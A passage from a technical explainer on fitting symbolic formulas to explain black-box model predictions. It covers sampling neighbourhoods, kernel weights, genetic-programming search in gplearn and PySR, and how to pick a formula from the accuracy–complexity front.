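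For a single standard normal number, the average of exp(−au²) is 1/√(1 + 2a). The variables are independent, so their averages multiply. Squaring a weight doubles r, which gives

$$E[w] = (1+2r)^{-d/2}, \qquad E[w^2] = (1+4r)^{-d/2}$$

and therefore, for large N,

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{N} \approx \frac{E[w]^2}{E[w^2]} = \left(\frac{\sqrt{1+4r}}{1+2r}\right)^{d}$$

If the squared kernel width equals the sampling variance, r = 1 and the share is (√5/3)^d, or about 0.745^d, so each additional variable reduces the effective number of samples by about a quarter. The table gives this number for 500 samples.

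| Variables d | s² = σ² | s² = σ²/2 | s² = σ²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 278 | 375 | 444 |
| 8 | 48 | 158 | 312 |
| 13 | 11 | 77 | 233 |
| 30 | under 1 | 7 | 85 |
| 61 | under 1 | under 1 | 14 |

A value under 1 means that the one or two samples nearest to x\* carry almost all the weight. A formula can fit those samples perfectly and still contain no information about f. At r = 1 and 30 variables, getting 500 effective samples would take about 3.4 million queries.

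Tan and colleagues score explanations with weights whose squared width equals the neighbours' variance. If the fit uses the same width, the three columns correspond to sampling with the neighbours' full variance, half their variance, and half their standard deviation. With 30 variables, the inconsistency in the tutorial would then be the difference between 7 and 85 effective samples.

### Balancing real and synthetic points

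Kernel weights shrink the synthetic points' total influence, but not that of the real points, whose weight stays at M. At r = 1, the weights of N synthetic points add up to about N/3^(d/2), and those of the real points to MJ. With M = 1 and 500 synthetic points, the balance changes completely with the number of variables:

- With 2 variables and J = 10, the synthetic weights total 167 and the real ones 10, so the fit is almost entirely synthetic.
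- With 8 variables and J = 30, as for the Pima diabetes data in the benchmark, the totals are 6 and 30, and real points have five-sixths of the weight.
- With 30 variables and J = 22, as for the breast cancer data, the totals are 0.00003 and 22. The synthetic points might as well not be there, and the search has 22 points on which to choose among 30 variables.

Setting M to the sum of the synthetic weights divided by J gives both groups equal influence. In the diabetes case, M would be about 0.2. This does not help in the breast cancer case, where it would only balance 22 real points against one or two synthetic ones.

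Widening the kernel restores the number of effective samples. If σ² grows in proportion to d, as it does in LIME's default, the effective share approaches 100% as d increases. But the weights are then nearly equal, so the fit is only as local as the samples themselves.

A better solution is to drop the weights and concentrate the samples where the kernel would have given them more weight. For this kernel, the samples come from an unweighted Gaussian with variance σ²/2, so GPX's simpler scheme avoids the problem, provided the variables are scaled. Shrestha and colleagues do the same for other kernels by drawing a random direction and then a random distance from a distribution that includes the kernel. All 500 samples then have full weight, and M has to be about 23 for the 22 real neighbours to have as much influence as the samples.

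They also report that LEMON, the linear method that samples this way, had 47% less error than LIME on average. Both methods fit linear surrogates, so most of the gain presumably comes from sampling. But the test points came from the same kind of distribution as LEMON's samples, which favours LEMON.

Even with direct sampling, the typical distance from x\* is s√d, so moving 30 variables by half a standard deviation each puts a sample 2.7 standard deviations away. Dividing s by √d keeps the distance fixed as d grows, but then each variable barely moves. Holding some variables at their values in x\* usually helps more, starting with those that nobody can change or that f ignores near x\*. This makes the explanation conditional on those values and the search much easier.

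### Inputs that could not exist

Adding noise to each variable independently does not preserve the relations between variables. The breast cancer data, for example, include the perimeter and the area of cell nuclei. Perturbing them independently produces some nuclei whose perimeter is too short to enclose their area. The model still returns an output for these samples, but its training did not determine what that output should be. A formula may use several terms to match these outputs.

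Anwar and colleagues raise this objection to LIME and cite CHILLI, an adaptation that generates samples according to the distribution of the training data near x\*. The user still has to choose how close to x\* counts as near. A simple alternative preserves the correlations between variables by drawing noise with the neighbours' covariance matrix instead of their separate variances. But 22 neighbours span at most 21 directions, so with 30 variables the noise has zero variance in at least nine directions.

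If perimeter and area always rise together, however, realistic samples can't show which of the two the model uses. Formulas in either variable will fit equally well, and the search will pick one more or less by accident. An unrealistic sample in which only one of them rises would show which the model uses. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden variable needs such samples if the variable has a close stand-in, while a doctor asking about a patient is better served by realistic ones. SLIME's mixture is a reasonable compromise, but only if M is set according to which purpose matters more.

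Categorical variables cause a cruder version of the problem. *One-hot coding* turns a variable such as occupation into a row of yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is 1. The original Adult census data have 14 input columns, and Tan and colleagues' version has 108, which suggests this kind of coding. Adding Gaussian noise to such columns produces samples with values like 0.7 for clerk and 0.4 for farmer. The product of two columns from the same variable is zero for every real person but not for these samples, so a formula can contain a meaningless interaction.

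If all the neighbours share an occupation, those columns have zero variance, so the noise never changes the occupation. The formula will then omit occupation, however much f depends on it. Drawing a whole category at a time, from the neighbours or from the full data, and setting the columns to match fixes both faults.

### Neighbourhoods with only one class

A classifier may give every sample the same label if the point is far from its boundary. The best formula for the labels is then a constant, which has perfect fidelity. Nearly the same thing happened in SymTorch's spiral demonstration, where the constant 0.9994 alone fits almost exactly.

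The same problem can be harder to notice when the model outputs probabilities. When Shrestha and colleagues explained a naive Bayes classifier on breast cancer data, LEMON's error was 0.263 at a kernel width of 1 but 0.001 at LIME's default width of about 4.2. The error was probably lower because the classifier returned nearly the same probability almost everywhere in the larger region, not because a linear model described the classifier better there.

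It therefore helps to count the labels and check the spread of f's outputs before starting a search. If the labels are all the same but the log-odds vary, the search can fit the log-odds instead. If nothing varies, no change of the size considered alters the prediction, which may be all the explanation a user needs.

As another remedy, Laugel and colleagues proposed in 2018 to sample around the boundary instead of around x\*. Their method searches outward from x\* in growing spheres until it finds a point that f classifies differently, then draws samples uniformly from a sphere around that point. With a linear surrogate, its average local fidelity on the credit data was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for LIME's default and 0.70 for LIME with a narrower kernel.

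This is useful for finding what would have to change for the decision to change. It is less suitable for fitting a formula if the reader wants to know how the output behaves at x\* itself, because x\* may lie outside the sampled sphere, where a non-linear formula can be very inaccurate. Anwar and colleagues point out that the method may also not apply to a model that predicts a number, since such a model has no decision boundary.

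### Letting the model set the neighbourhood

Anwar and colleagues' own method, MASALA, works for numerical predictions and uses the behaviour of f instead of distance. For each variable separately, it fits a small linear regression of f's predictions on the variable's values around each training point. It then groups points that have similar regression coefficients, values and density of surrounding data. The number of groups adjusts automatically because the algorithm merges any that contain too few points or cover too little of the variable's range.

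MASALA divides each variable into ranges in which the predictions follow a roughly straight line. The neighbourhood of x\* is the set of training points in the same range as x\* on every variable, and MASALA fits a linear model to f's outputs at those points. It draws no random samples, so it uses only real inputs and returns the same explanation every time.

Anwar and colleagues tested it on a model of turbofan engine life and a model of air temperature at Heathrow, and report higher fidelity and consistency than LIME and CHILLI. But they measured fidelity as the error at x\* alone, averaged over 20 points, so a constant equal to f(x\*) would score perfectly.

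The method can also leave too few points when there are many variables. If each of d independent variables is split into three ranges with equal numbers of points, a neighbourhood contains about one point in 3^d. With 8 variables, that is about 7 of the engine data's roughly 46,000 points. A formula search needs many more than that, although a neighbourhood would contain more points if the variables were correlated.

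Looking at one variable at a time can also miss interactions. If f = x₁x₂ and x₂ is spread evenly around zero, the predictions show no trend against x₁, because the upward and downward slopes cancel. MASALA would probably treat the whole range of x₁ as one linear region, although f is far from linear there.

MASALA's criterion is also too strict for a symbolic explainer. It ends the neighbourhood where f bends, but the reason for wanting a formula is to describe that bend. One could instead join the range that contains x\* to the adjacent ranges and fit a formula across the bend.

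## Searching for formulas that fit

Once f has returned an output for every sample, the search needs only the table of inputs and outputs. It can score millions of formulas without querying f again, so a slow model slows down the sampling but not the search.

### How a population of formulas evolves

Most of the random trees in the first population fit badly. The program gives each tree a *fitness*, a score based on its error on the samples and often on its size. It then repeats three steps.

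1. Select parents. In *tournament selection*, the program draws a few trees at random and keeps the fittest as a parent. The larger the tournament, the more often the best trees win.
2. Make new trees. *Crossover* replaces a branch of one parent with a branch from another. *Mutation* makes a random change to a single parent. Some parents go through unchanged.
3. Score the new trees and put them in place of the old ones.

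The program stops after a fixed number of generations, or earlier if a tree fits well enough.

*Point mutation* changes a node but keeps the shape of the tree, so × might become +, or one variable might become another. *Subtree mutation* replaces a branch with a new random one. *Hoist mutation* replaces a branch with a smaller part of itself, which shortens the formula.

Suppose f = x₁x₂, and take four samples near (2, 3) in which x₁ is 2 or 3 and x₂ is 3 or 4. A crossover and a hoist mutation can find the exact formula from two poor ones:

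```
 parent A      parent B        child        after hoist
    ×             +              ×               ×
   / \           / \            / \             / \
 x₁   3        x₂  0.5        x₁   +          x₁   x₂
                                  / \
                                x₂  0.5
```

Parent A, 3x₁, has a mean squared error of 3.25, and parent B, x₂ + 0.5, has a mean squared error of 26.25. Crossover replaces the 3 in A with B. The child, x₁(x₂ + 0.5), has an error of 1.625, half that of the better parent. Hoist mutation then replaces the branch x₂ + 0.5 with its own x₂, which leaves x₁x₂, with an error of zero.

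Parent B fits far worse than A, but it contains the variable that A lacks, so it helps when weak trees occasionally win a tournament. Many crossovers only make the fit worse. For example, if A had replaced the 0.5 in B, the child would have been x₂ + 3x₁, with an error of 5.75.

### Fitting the constants

A tree can have the right form and still lose because of one bad constant. If f = sin(20x), with x between 0 and 2π, the formula sin(19x) has a mean squared error of 1, while the constant 0 has an error of 0.5. A tournament between the two would keep the constant 0 and discard sin(19x), whose only fault is a coefficient that is 5% too low.

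The Python library gplearn, which GPX uses, draws constants at random and has no step that tunes them. Ferreira and colleagues give a "search interval" of −100 to 100, presumably the range for these draws. If the draws are uniform, about one in 2,000 falls within 10% of 0.5. Evolution can also build a constant by combining others. It must have done so in their formula for diabetes progression, which contains the constant 158.525, a value outside that interval.

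PySR adds a numerical optimiser that adjusts the constants in a tree to reduce its error. In the example above, the optimiser would change the 0.5 in x₁(x₂ + 0.5) to about zero, and a later deletion could remove the leftover term.

### gplearn and PySR

GPX evolves a single population of 100 trees. It makes 70% of new trees by crossover, 10% by point mutation and 5% by hoist mutation, and most of the rest are copies. Ferreira and colleagues left the other settings at gplearn's defaults, which in current versions include 20 generations and tournaments of 20 trees. GPX therefore scores about 2,000 trees for each explanation.

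A tournament of 20 is large for a population of 100. The best tree enters about 18% of tournaments and wins them all, so roughly 18 of the 100 trees in the next generation descend from it. In gplearn's default population of 1,000, 2% of the trees would. GPX's smaller population saves time but loses variety quickly.

PySR evolves several populations side by side. As Tan and colleagues summarise the algorithm, a tournament usually involves two trees. The fitter one wins with a fixed probability, and otherwise the next fittest gets the same chance. A copy of the winner mutates or exchanges branches with the runner-up, and PySR may reject the result, with a probability that depends on its fitness. After a set number of tournaments, PySR may simplify trees (x + x + x becomes 3x) or optimise their constants. Trees occasionally migrate between populations, which lets useful branches spread. Because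 the populations are otherwise separate, one early success is less likely to take over all of them.

PySR also records the best formula found so far at each complexity, so a long, accurate formula can't displace a short one. The user gets the whole list, along with a suggested choice based on how much the error drops for each added node.

| | GPX with gplearn | SymTorch with PySR |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | One, of 100 trees | Several |
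| Operators | +, −, ×, ÷ | +, ×, 1/x, sin, exp |
| Constants | Random draws | Numerical optimisation |
| Length of search | 20 generations | 400 iterations |
| Result | One formula | The best formula at each complexity |

One PySR iteration includes many tournaments in each population, so 400 iterations is a much longer search than 20 generations. Tan and colleagues raised the number of iterations to 600 for their benchmark of local explanations.

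### Choosing the operators

The operators determine which formulas a search can produce and how many nodes each one needs. SymTorch's defaults don't include subtraction, so x₁ − x₂ becomes x₁ + (−1)x₂ and takes five nodes instead of three. They don't include comparisons either, so a search with these settings can only approximate the jumps in a random forest's predictions.

Operator costs discourage some functions without forbidding them. SymTorch counts a sine or an exponential as three nodes. Tan and colleagues fitted a formula to a neural network that had learned how heat spreads along a rod, and the search returned

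$$\sin(3.144x)\; e^{-1.981t}$$

which has the form of the exact solution. The sine and its argument cost six, the exponential and its argument cost six, and the multiplication costs one, for a total of 13. With every operator at a cost of one, the total would be nine. At the higher price, a search keeps a sine only if the sine reduces the error more than several additions or multiplications would.

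Nesting limits forbid some combinations outright, such as sin(sin(x)) and exp(exp(x)) in the heat experiment. Tan and colleagues set a stricter limit when they studied a language model's arithmetic, allowing only a single variable or constant inside a sine or an exponential. That limit would have ruled out the heat formula, since both of its arguments have three nodes.

Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Decomposable Neuro Symbolic Regression*, report what a large operator set can lead to. They gave PySR hyperbolic functions as well as the usual ones and asked it to recover

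$$\frac{1 - x_1^2}{\sin(2\pi x_0) + 1.5}$$

In one run, PySR returned a formula whose denominator was six nested exponential and hyperbolic functions. Such a formula is too complicated to be a useful explanation, and a limit on nesting would have prevented it.

Sines need particular care with ordinary tables. One of the SLIME explanations in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, for a network that predicts diabetes, contains the term

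$$\frac{1}{\sin(x_5) - 0.71}$$

In the usual column order of these data, x₅ is body mass index. The term goes to infinity twice in every 6.3 units of body mass index, which has no plausible medical meaning. The formula still agreed with the network's class on 97% of the test points, weighted by the kernel, because its constants make the term negligible except very close to the values where it goes to infinity. For data without cycles, a sensible starting set of operators is +, −, × and ÷, plus a comparison if f is a forest.

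Division causes trouble because a denominator can come close to zero. gplearn uses *protected division*, which returns 1 whenever the denominator lies between −0.001 and 0.001. This keeps the search from crashing, but it means gplearn scores a slightly different formula from the one it prints. At x₂ = 0.0005, the printed formula 5/x₂ gives 10,000, while gplearn uses 1. Ferreira and colleagues' second formula for the Boston forest divides one variable by another, so anyone using such a formula should check for samples where the denominator is near zero. PySR's 1/x operator doesn't have this protection.

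Adding a derived variable sometimes helps more than adding an operator. To find the forces between particles, Tan and colleagues supplied the distance r between each pair, along with its horizontal and vertical components. The search could not have constructed r because its operators did not include a square root and its limits prevented it from building one out of exponentials and logarithms. Someone explaining a credit model could likewise supply the ratio of debt to income, provided the program computes it from the debt and income in each sample.

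### What a search costs

A short calculation shows how fast the number of possible formulas grows. Suppose that + and × are the only operators, and consider trees with nine nodes, four of them operators and five of them leaves. There are 14 shapes for such a tree. Each operator can be + or ×, and each leaf can be one of the d variables or a constant, so the number of trees is

$$14 \times 2^4 \times (d+1)^5$$

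| Variables d | Trees with nine nodes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54,432 |
| 8 | 13 million |
| 13 | 120 million |
| 30 | 6.4 billion |
| 108 | 3.4 trillion |

Many of these trees represent the same function, such as x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₁, but the search also has to find values for the constants. For 13 variables, GPX's 2,000 trees would be at most one in 60,000 of this restricted set. Evolution guides the search, but it has to find a promising part of the space before it can improve on anything.

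Morales and Sheppard cite a 2022 proof by Virgolin and Pissis that symbolic regression is *NP-hard*. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can find the best formula for every data set in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This result concerns the worst case, and searches often find short formulas in two or three variables. But failing to find a good formula doesn't prove that none exists.

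Tan and colleagues report run times only for global fits, which they ran on an Apple M4 Max processor with 14 cores and 36 GB of memory.

| What the formula describes | Inputs | Iterations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on three physical equations | 1 or 2 | 1,000 | About 5 minutes each |
| A network trained on chaotic motion | 3 | 400 | 5–10 minutes |
| The interaction between two particles | 7 | 7,000 | About 10 minutes |
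| A language model's arithmetic | 1 to 6 | 5,000 | 5–15 minutes per task |

They give no time for a local fit. Each fit in their local benchmark used at most 600 points, while the searches for the physical equations and the particles used 5,000, so a local fit should be quicker. If time grows with iterations multiplied by points, these two cases imply about five to twenty seconds for a local fit, plus the time PySR takes to start. This is a rough estimate, because the published times don't scale neatly.

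Every explained prediction needs a new search. Ferreira and colleagues produced 6,000 GPX explanations but don't report how long they took. Run one after another, that many searches would take 17 hours at ten seconds each, or 21 days at five minutes each. SymTorch fits a separate formula to each output, so explaining all the probabilities of a three-class model triples the work. LIME avoids these searches by solving a small regression problem instead. Searching for a formula is practical for a few disputed decisions, but probably not for every decision a busy system makes.

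### Dividing the problem into smaller searches

If a model contains one unknown function inside another, and each has N candidate formulas, a joint search covers N² combinations, while separate searches cover only 2N formulas. Tan and colleagues use this argument to explain why they can recover a force law from a network that computes each interaction in its own component. We can't inspect the components of a black box, but we can still choose inputs that isolate one variable at a time.

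Morales and Sheppard's method, SeTGAP, does this for a whole model. Its steps are as follows:

1. Vary one variable, hold the others at random values, and query the model. Repeat this with different held values to get ten sets of 3,000 points.
2. Give the ten sets to a transformer, a type of neural network that Morales and Sheppard trained on a million synthetic examples. It proposes *skeletons*, which are formulas with blanks for the constants, such as c₁sin(c₂x + c₃).
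3. Merge the skeletons, one variable at a time. A genetic algorithm tries constants in each merged skeleton, and the program keeps the best few.
4. Fit the constants of the final formula.

When one variable is held fixed, f = x₁x₂ is a straight line in the other. The slope in x₁ depends on x₂, so the constants in one variable's skeleton may depend on the other variable. One possible merged form is c₁(x₁ + c₂)(x₂ + c₃), which becomes x₁x₂ when c₁ = 1 and c₂ = c₃ = 0.

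Until the last step, SeTGAP scores skeletons by their correlation with the model's outputs instead of by squared error. Correlation doesn't depend on scale or offset, so a correct skeleton doesn't score lower just because its outputs are twice as large as the model's.

On 13 synthetic functions of two to four variables, SeTGAP recovered every correct form in all ten runs. The six competing methods, including PySR, each recovered at most seven in any run. But all of these functions have exact formulas, which a trained model rarely has near an arbitrary input. SeTGAP was also slower than all its competitors, and Morales and Sheppard say that merging becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows. The transformer is also limited by its training on expressions with at most seven operators, and SeTGAP failed on a benchmark function whose skeleton needed eight.

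SeTGAP's last step fits the formula's constants to the original data, but a local explainer should fit them to f's outputs in the neighbourhood. On one function, SeTGAP's formula had a mean squared error of 0.08 outside the training range, compared with 31 for the network it came from. This is good evidence that SeTGAP found the true function, but it also means that the formula's outputs differ from the network's outside that range.

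### Very many inputs

Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025), in *From Embeddings to Equations*, evolve formulas from *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a transformer computes from a text or an image. The embeddings they use contain between 768 and 1,152 numbers. Their method divides these numbers into separate groups, evolves a population of formulas for each group, and adds the resulting formulas to get a score for each class.

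Dividing the inputs into groups keeps every input available but shrinks each search. Splitting 768 inputs into eight groups of 96, for example, would cut the number of possible pairs from 294,528 to 36,480. However, no formula can then multiply inputs from different groups. The formulas reached F1 scores of about 0.99 on two image-classification tasks and on matching images to captions, and about 0.95 on classifying sentiment. But they classify all examples instead of explaining one prediction, and a single number in an embedding usually has no meaning a reader would recognise.

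Tan and colleagues instead reduce the number of inputs. Before fitting formulas to layers of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they applied principal component analysis, which replaces many variables with a few weighted sums. This reduced the inputs from 1,536 to 32 and the outputs to eight. Replacing one layer with formulas raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.444. The reduction alone raised it by 0.451, so the formulas did not increase perplexity further in that case.

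In another layer, the reduction alone raised perplexity by 4.8, but adding the formulas raised it by 1,982. The formulas presumably produced extreme values on inputs unlike those used to fit them. This approach also makes an explanation harder to read, because each principal component is a sum over all 1,536 inputs. For a table with named columns, holding some variables fixed also reduces the search, and the remaining variables keep their names.

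### Smoothing the model before fitting

If f is jagged, a short formula can't follow it closely. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, deal with this by training a smoother network in the first place. (Fong and Motani also invented SLIME.) One of their methods adds the squared slope of f to the usual training error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\nabla f(x_i)\rVert^2$$

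Here yᵢ is the true answer for training input xᵢ, and λ sets how strongly training favours a flat function. The other method penalises large weight matrices, which limits how steep the network can be anywhere, including where there are no data.

They tested both methods on 20 data sets with 50 runs each, fitting global formulas with gplearn. The formulas' average R² on test data rose by 0.053 with the slope penalty and by 0.036 with the weight penalty. Formulas from smoothed networks had a higher average R² on all 20 data sets. These averages overstate the typical gain. With the slope penalty, the median gain in their results is about 0.03, and three data sets account for more than half of the total gain. The R² also appears to measure how well the formulas predict the true answers rather than how closely they match the network.

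Smoothing can make the network itself much less accurate. On California house prices, a slope penalty with λ = 0.3 cut the network's average slope from 34.9 to 0.39, but it also lowered R² from 0.77 to 0.56, a loss of more than a quarter of the variance the network had explained. Dhar and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from smoothing as small, which may be true with a smaller λ.

Smoothing the model by retraining it isn't an option when the model must be explained as it stands, because the formula would then describe the retrained network. The closest substitute is to average f's outputs over small random shifts of each sample and fit the formula to the averages. This requires more queries, and anyone presenting the formula should state that it describes f's average behaviour over shifts of that size.

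### How a failed search looks

*Bloat* is growth in the size of formulas without a matching improvement in fit. Morales and Sheppard link it to redundancy, since many different trees represent almost the same function, and genetic programming tends towards the larger ones. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, SLIME produced this formula for the probability of one class around a point in the iris data:

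$$x_2\left((x_3x_2^2 + 0.17)\,x_2\left(\epsilon x_0 - \frac{\epsilon x_2^2}{x_1 - 2.78}\right)\right) + 1.00$$

Each ε is a small constant. The reported cross-entropy of 0.02 implies that the network was nearly certain throughout the neighbourhood, so the constant 1 would probably have fitted almost as well. A limit on formula size prevents the worst cases, and Tan and colleagues set it at 25 for the particle forces and 35 for the chaotic motion. Penalising size and using hoist mutations more often also help.

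Early convergence happens when one family of trees takes over the population before the search has explored enough alternatives. The best error stops falling after a few generations, and most trees share the same branches. Larger populations, smaller tournaments and several separate populations all slow this down, and a new search from a different random seed may avoid it.

A search may also return only the largest term of a function. One of Morales and Sheppard's test functions is roughly 0.61x₀x₁ plus a sine term of height 1.1, and in one run PySR returned only 0.61x₀x₁. Either the search never found the sine term or PySR's selection rule picked the shorter formula. A user can tell which by checking whether the longer formulas in PySR's record include the sine term.

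Badly fitted constants are easier to detect. A user can keep the final formula's form and refit its constants with a standard optimiser from several starting values. If the error falls sharply, the search had not finished, and it may have discarded better forms because their constants were also badly fitted. A constant can also be off because the formula lacks a term. Tan and colleagues' formula for a damped oscillator has a frequency of 19.6, where the true value is 19.9, and omits a small shift in the timing of the wave. The lower frequency partly compensates for the missing shift, so correcting the frequency alone could make the fit worse.

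## Choosing one formula from the candidates

PySR often returns a list of fifteen or more formulas, but the reader of an explanation usually gets one. PySR's default choice favours accuracy more than most explanations need.

### The accuracy–complexity front

The *accuracy–complexity front*, or Pareto front, is the set of formulas that no other candidate beats on both error and complexity. Along the front, each longer formula has a lower error than the one before it.

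*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) suggests that treating error and formula size as separate goals in the search, then picking the final formula with a good heuristic, is better than minimising error alone.

PySR's heuristic is a score for each formula on the front:

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\ln(\text{loss}_j/\text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j - \text{complexity}_{j-1}}$$

Here j indexes the formulas from shortest to longest. If two extra nodes halve the loss, the score is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35. A high score means that a small increase in complexity greatly improved accuracy.

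Tan and colleagues write that PySR picks the formula with the highest score. PySR's documentation adds that, by default, only formulas with a loss at most 1.5 times the lowest are eligible. This condition is reasonable for noisy measurements, because the loss levels off near the noise level and several formulas qualify. Most trained models produce outputs without noise, so the loss can keep falling as formulas grow, and the condition may exclude every short formula.

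### The two-spiral front

The spiral demonstration in SymTorch's tutorial shows what this can do. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and learned from 800 points. The point of interest is (8.23, 3.42), and the neighbourhood consists of 50 real points and 10,000 synthetic ones, each with the network's class label. The operators include a comparison, which costs two, and a cosine, which costs three. After 1,000 iterations, the front had eight formulas:

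| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9994 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |
| 5 | 1.094 − 0.776/x₀ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.013 |
| 6 | 1 if x₀ > 5.840, else 0 | 3.57 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.64 |
| 8 | Nearly the same rule | 3.57 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 1 if x₀ + 0.011x₁ > 5.850, else 0 | 3.14 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.063 |
| 12 | Another slanted boundary | 2.78 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.062 |
| 14 | Another slanted boundary | 2.78 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00002 |
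| 15 | 1 if x₀(0.540 + 0.049 cos x₁) > 2.907, else 0 | 0 | Infinite |

The labels are 0 or 1, so if a rule also returns 0 or 1, its loss is the share of the total weight on the samples it gets wrong. Class 0 has only about 0.06% of the weight, so the constant 1 already has a loss of only about 0.0006.

The threshold at 5.84 has an error of about one part in 28 million. If the package applies the weights in its stated objective, no sample weighs more than 1 and the total weight is at most 10,050. Misclassifying one real neighbour would then add at least one part in 10,050 to the error, so the threshold must classify all 50 correctly. By the same arithmetic, any synthetic sample it misclassifies lies at least 2.8 kernel widths from x\*.

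The threshold is only one unit more complex than the formula before it, so its score is ln(5.474 × 10⁻⁴ / 3.566 × 10⁻⁸) = 9.64. That earlier formula is almost useless, but if the search hadn't found it, the threshold would have been compared with the constant, which is five units simpler, and would have scored 1.94. A formula's score therefore depends partly on which other formulas the search found.

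PySR selected the formula with complexity 15. Its loss is zero, which makes its score infinite. No other formula has a loss within 1.5 times zero. If the search had stopped before finding it, the lowest loss would have been 2.78 × 10⁻⁸. The threshold would then have been eligible, and PySR would have selected it.

The selected formula puts the boundary at

$$x_0 = \frac{2.907}{0.540 + 0.049\cos x_1}$$

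which moves between about 4.93 and 5.92 as x₁ changes. At x₁ = 3.42, the height of the point of interest, it is at 5.90. A reader who asks how far x₀ must fall before the class changes gets 2.33 from this formula and 2.39 from the threshold.

Most readers should get the threshold formula, with a note that the boundary bends as x₁ changes. The two formulas disagree further from the explained point, for example at (5.4, 0), where the threshold gives class 0 and the longer formula gives class 1. Someone who cares about that region can query the network there. The boundary probably isn't vertical, as the longer formula indicates, but the cosine in that formula means little. A cosine can approximate a short stretch of a spiral arm, but the arm doesn't repeat every 6.28 units of x₁ as the cosine does.

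### Arithmetic in a small language model

Tan and colleagues' global formulas for the arithmetic of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct raise the same problem. SymTorch's *LLM Learned Operations* gives the fronts. For addition, the model answered 50 sums of two random whole numbers below 999:

| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1002.9 | 152,241 | 0 |
| 3 | x₀ + x₁ | 8,858 | 1.42 |
| 10 | x₀ + x₁ + 1/(0.854 − 0.0124x₀) | 1,657 | 1.57 |
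| 22 (selected) | A longer formula with 1/sin x₀ | 916 | 0.09 |
| 30 | The longest formula | 752 | 0.03 |

The correct rule is on the front, but its loss is far above 1.5 times the lowest, so it wasn't eligible. The same happened in multiplication, where the loss is 1.7 × 10¹⁰ for x₀x₁ and 3.9 × 10⁶ for the selected formula. For converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the straight line on the tutorial's front is 2.08x + 19.07, which has the right form but the wrong constants (they should be 1.8 and 32). Tan and colleagues report that the correct equation was on the front for all three tasks.

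The SymTorch paper interprets the extra terms as systematic errors of the model, but they could also come from overfitting, which SymTorch's tutorial warns about for the more complex equations.

Single answers seem to have produced the extra terms. In the addition formula with complexity 10, the fraction is small for most inputs but equals about −598 at x₀ = 69. If one of 50 answers is 598 too low, it adds 598²/50, or about 7,150, to the mean squared error. The fraction lowered the loss by 7,201, so almost all of its benefit seems to come from one sum that began with 69.

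Multiplication seems to follow the same pattern. If one wrong answer caused all of the loss for the formula x₀x₁, that answer was off by √(50 × 1.676 × 10¹⁰), or about 915,000. The extra term in the selected formula reaches −915,000 at x₀ = 933 and x₁ = 982, and two shorter formulas on the front have corrections of about the same size there. The correct product is 916,206, so the recorded answer was probably around 1,000.

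Both readings are partly right. The wrong answers are real outputs, and since the model always picked its most likely next word, it should give them again for the same prompts. But the formula generalizes from one wrong answer to every other input. The selected addition formula divides by sin x₀, and the sine of 355 is almost zero, so the formula gives about 10,200 for 355 + 100. Asking the model for that sum would probably refute the formula's prediction. Asking it to add 69 to twenty other numbers could show whether the error at 69 is systematic.

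The formulas describe the model together with the tutorial's code for reading its answers, so some of the errors may come from that code. The code looks for a boxed number and, as a late fallback, takes the first number after an equals sign. In the tutorial's own example, the model correctly converts 30 °C to 86 °F but doesn't box the answer. The first number after an equals sign is 54, from the step before adding 32, so the code would record 54.

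In the counting task, the correct rule wasn't on the Pareto front. The tutorial used 25 random strings of four binary digits. Only 16 such strings exist, so the selected formula fits seven constants to at most 16 distinct inputs. The shortest formula, the constant 2.92, is more informative. It is the model's average answer, and a random four-digit string contains two 1s on average, so the model seems to count about one too many.

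Tan and colleagues suggest a link between the errors and theoretical results showing that transformers of limited precision can't count exactly in arbitrarily long strings. But four digits are far too few for those results to explain the errors.

### Other selection rules

The simplest alternative is to set a *complexity budget*, the longest formula the reader can use, and take the most accurate formula within that limit. PySR's *Features and Options* describes a setting for the maximum size. A budget keeps the formula readable if size is a reasonable measure of readability, but it doesn't account for whether the last few nodes were worth adding. With a budget of ten, the spiral search would return the slanted boundary instead of the threshold, for a gain in accuracy of four parts in a billion.

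With an *error tolerance*, the user decides in advance how large an error would matter and takes the shortest formula whose error is smaller. On the spiral front, any tolerance between 0.000004% and 0.05% of the weight selects the threshold. A tolerance of 0.1% selects the constant, which hides the boundary, so a user who wants to see a rare change of class needs a strict tolerance. If no formula is accurate enough, the user should report that instead of relaxing the tolerance.

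For explanations, a tolerance is usually the best choice because it relates the error to a decision. The measure of error also matters, since with squared error, one sum out of 50 determined the shape of the addition formula. PySR can minimise absolute error instead, which gives a single large miss much less influence.

The *one-standard-error rule*, which comes from decision-tree pruning, selects the shortest formula whose average error is within one standard error of the lowest. Suppose the most accurate formula has a mean squared error of 0.010 on 100 fresh samples, and the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.020. The standard error is 0.020/√100 = 0.002, so a shorter formula with an error of 0.0115 is within the cutoff of 0.012.

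This rule suits data that are hard to collect, but a user can draw as many samples as they want from a black-box model. With 10,000 samples, the standard error falls to 0.0002, which rules out the shorter formula even though neither formula has changed. With enough samples, the rule nearly always picks the most accurate formula, however long it is.

*Information criteria* add a penalty for complexity to a measure of fit. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds ln n for each fitted constant, where n is the number of samples, and the Akaike criterion adds 2. Minimum description length (MDL) also penalizes the nodes in the formula and the precision of its constants.

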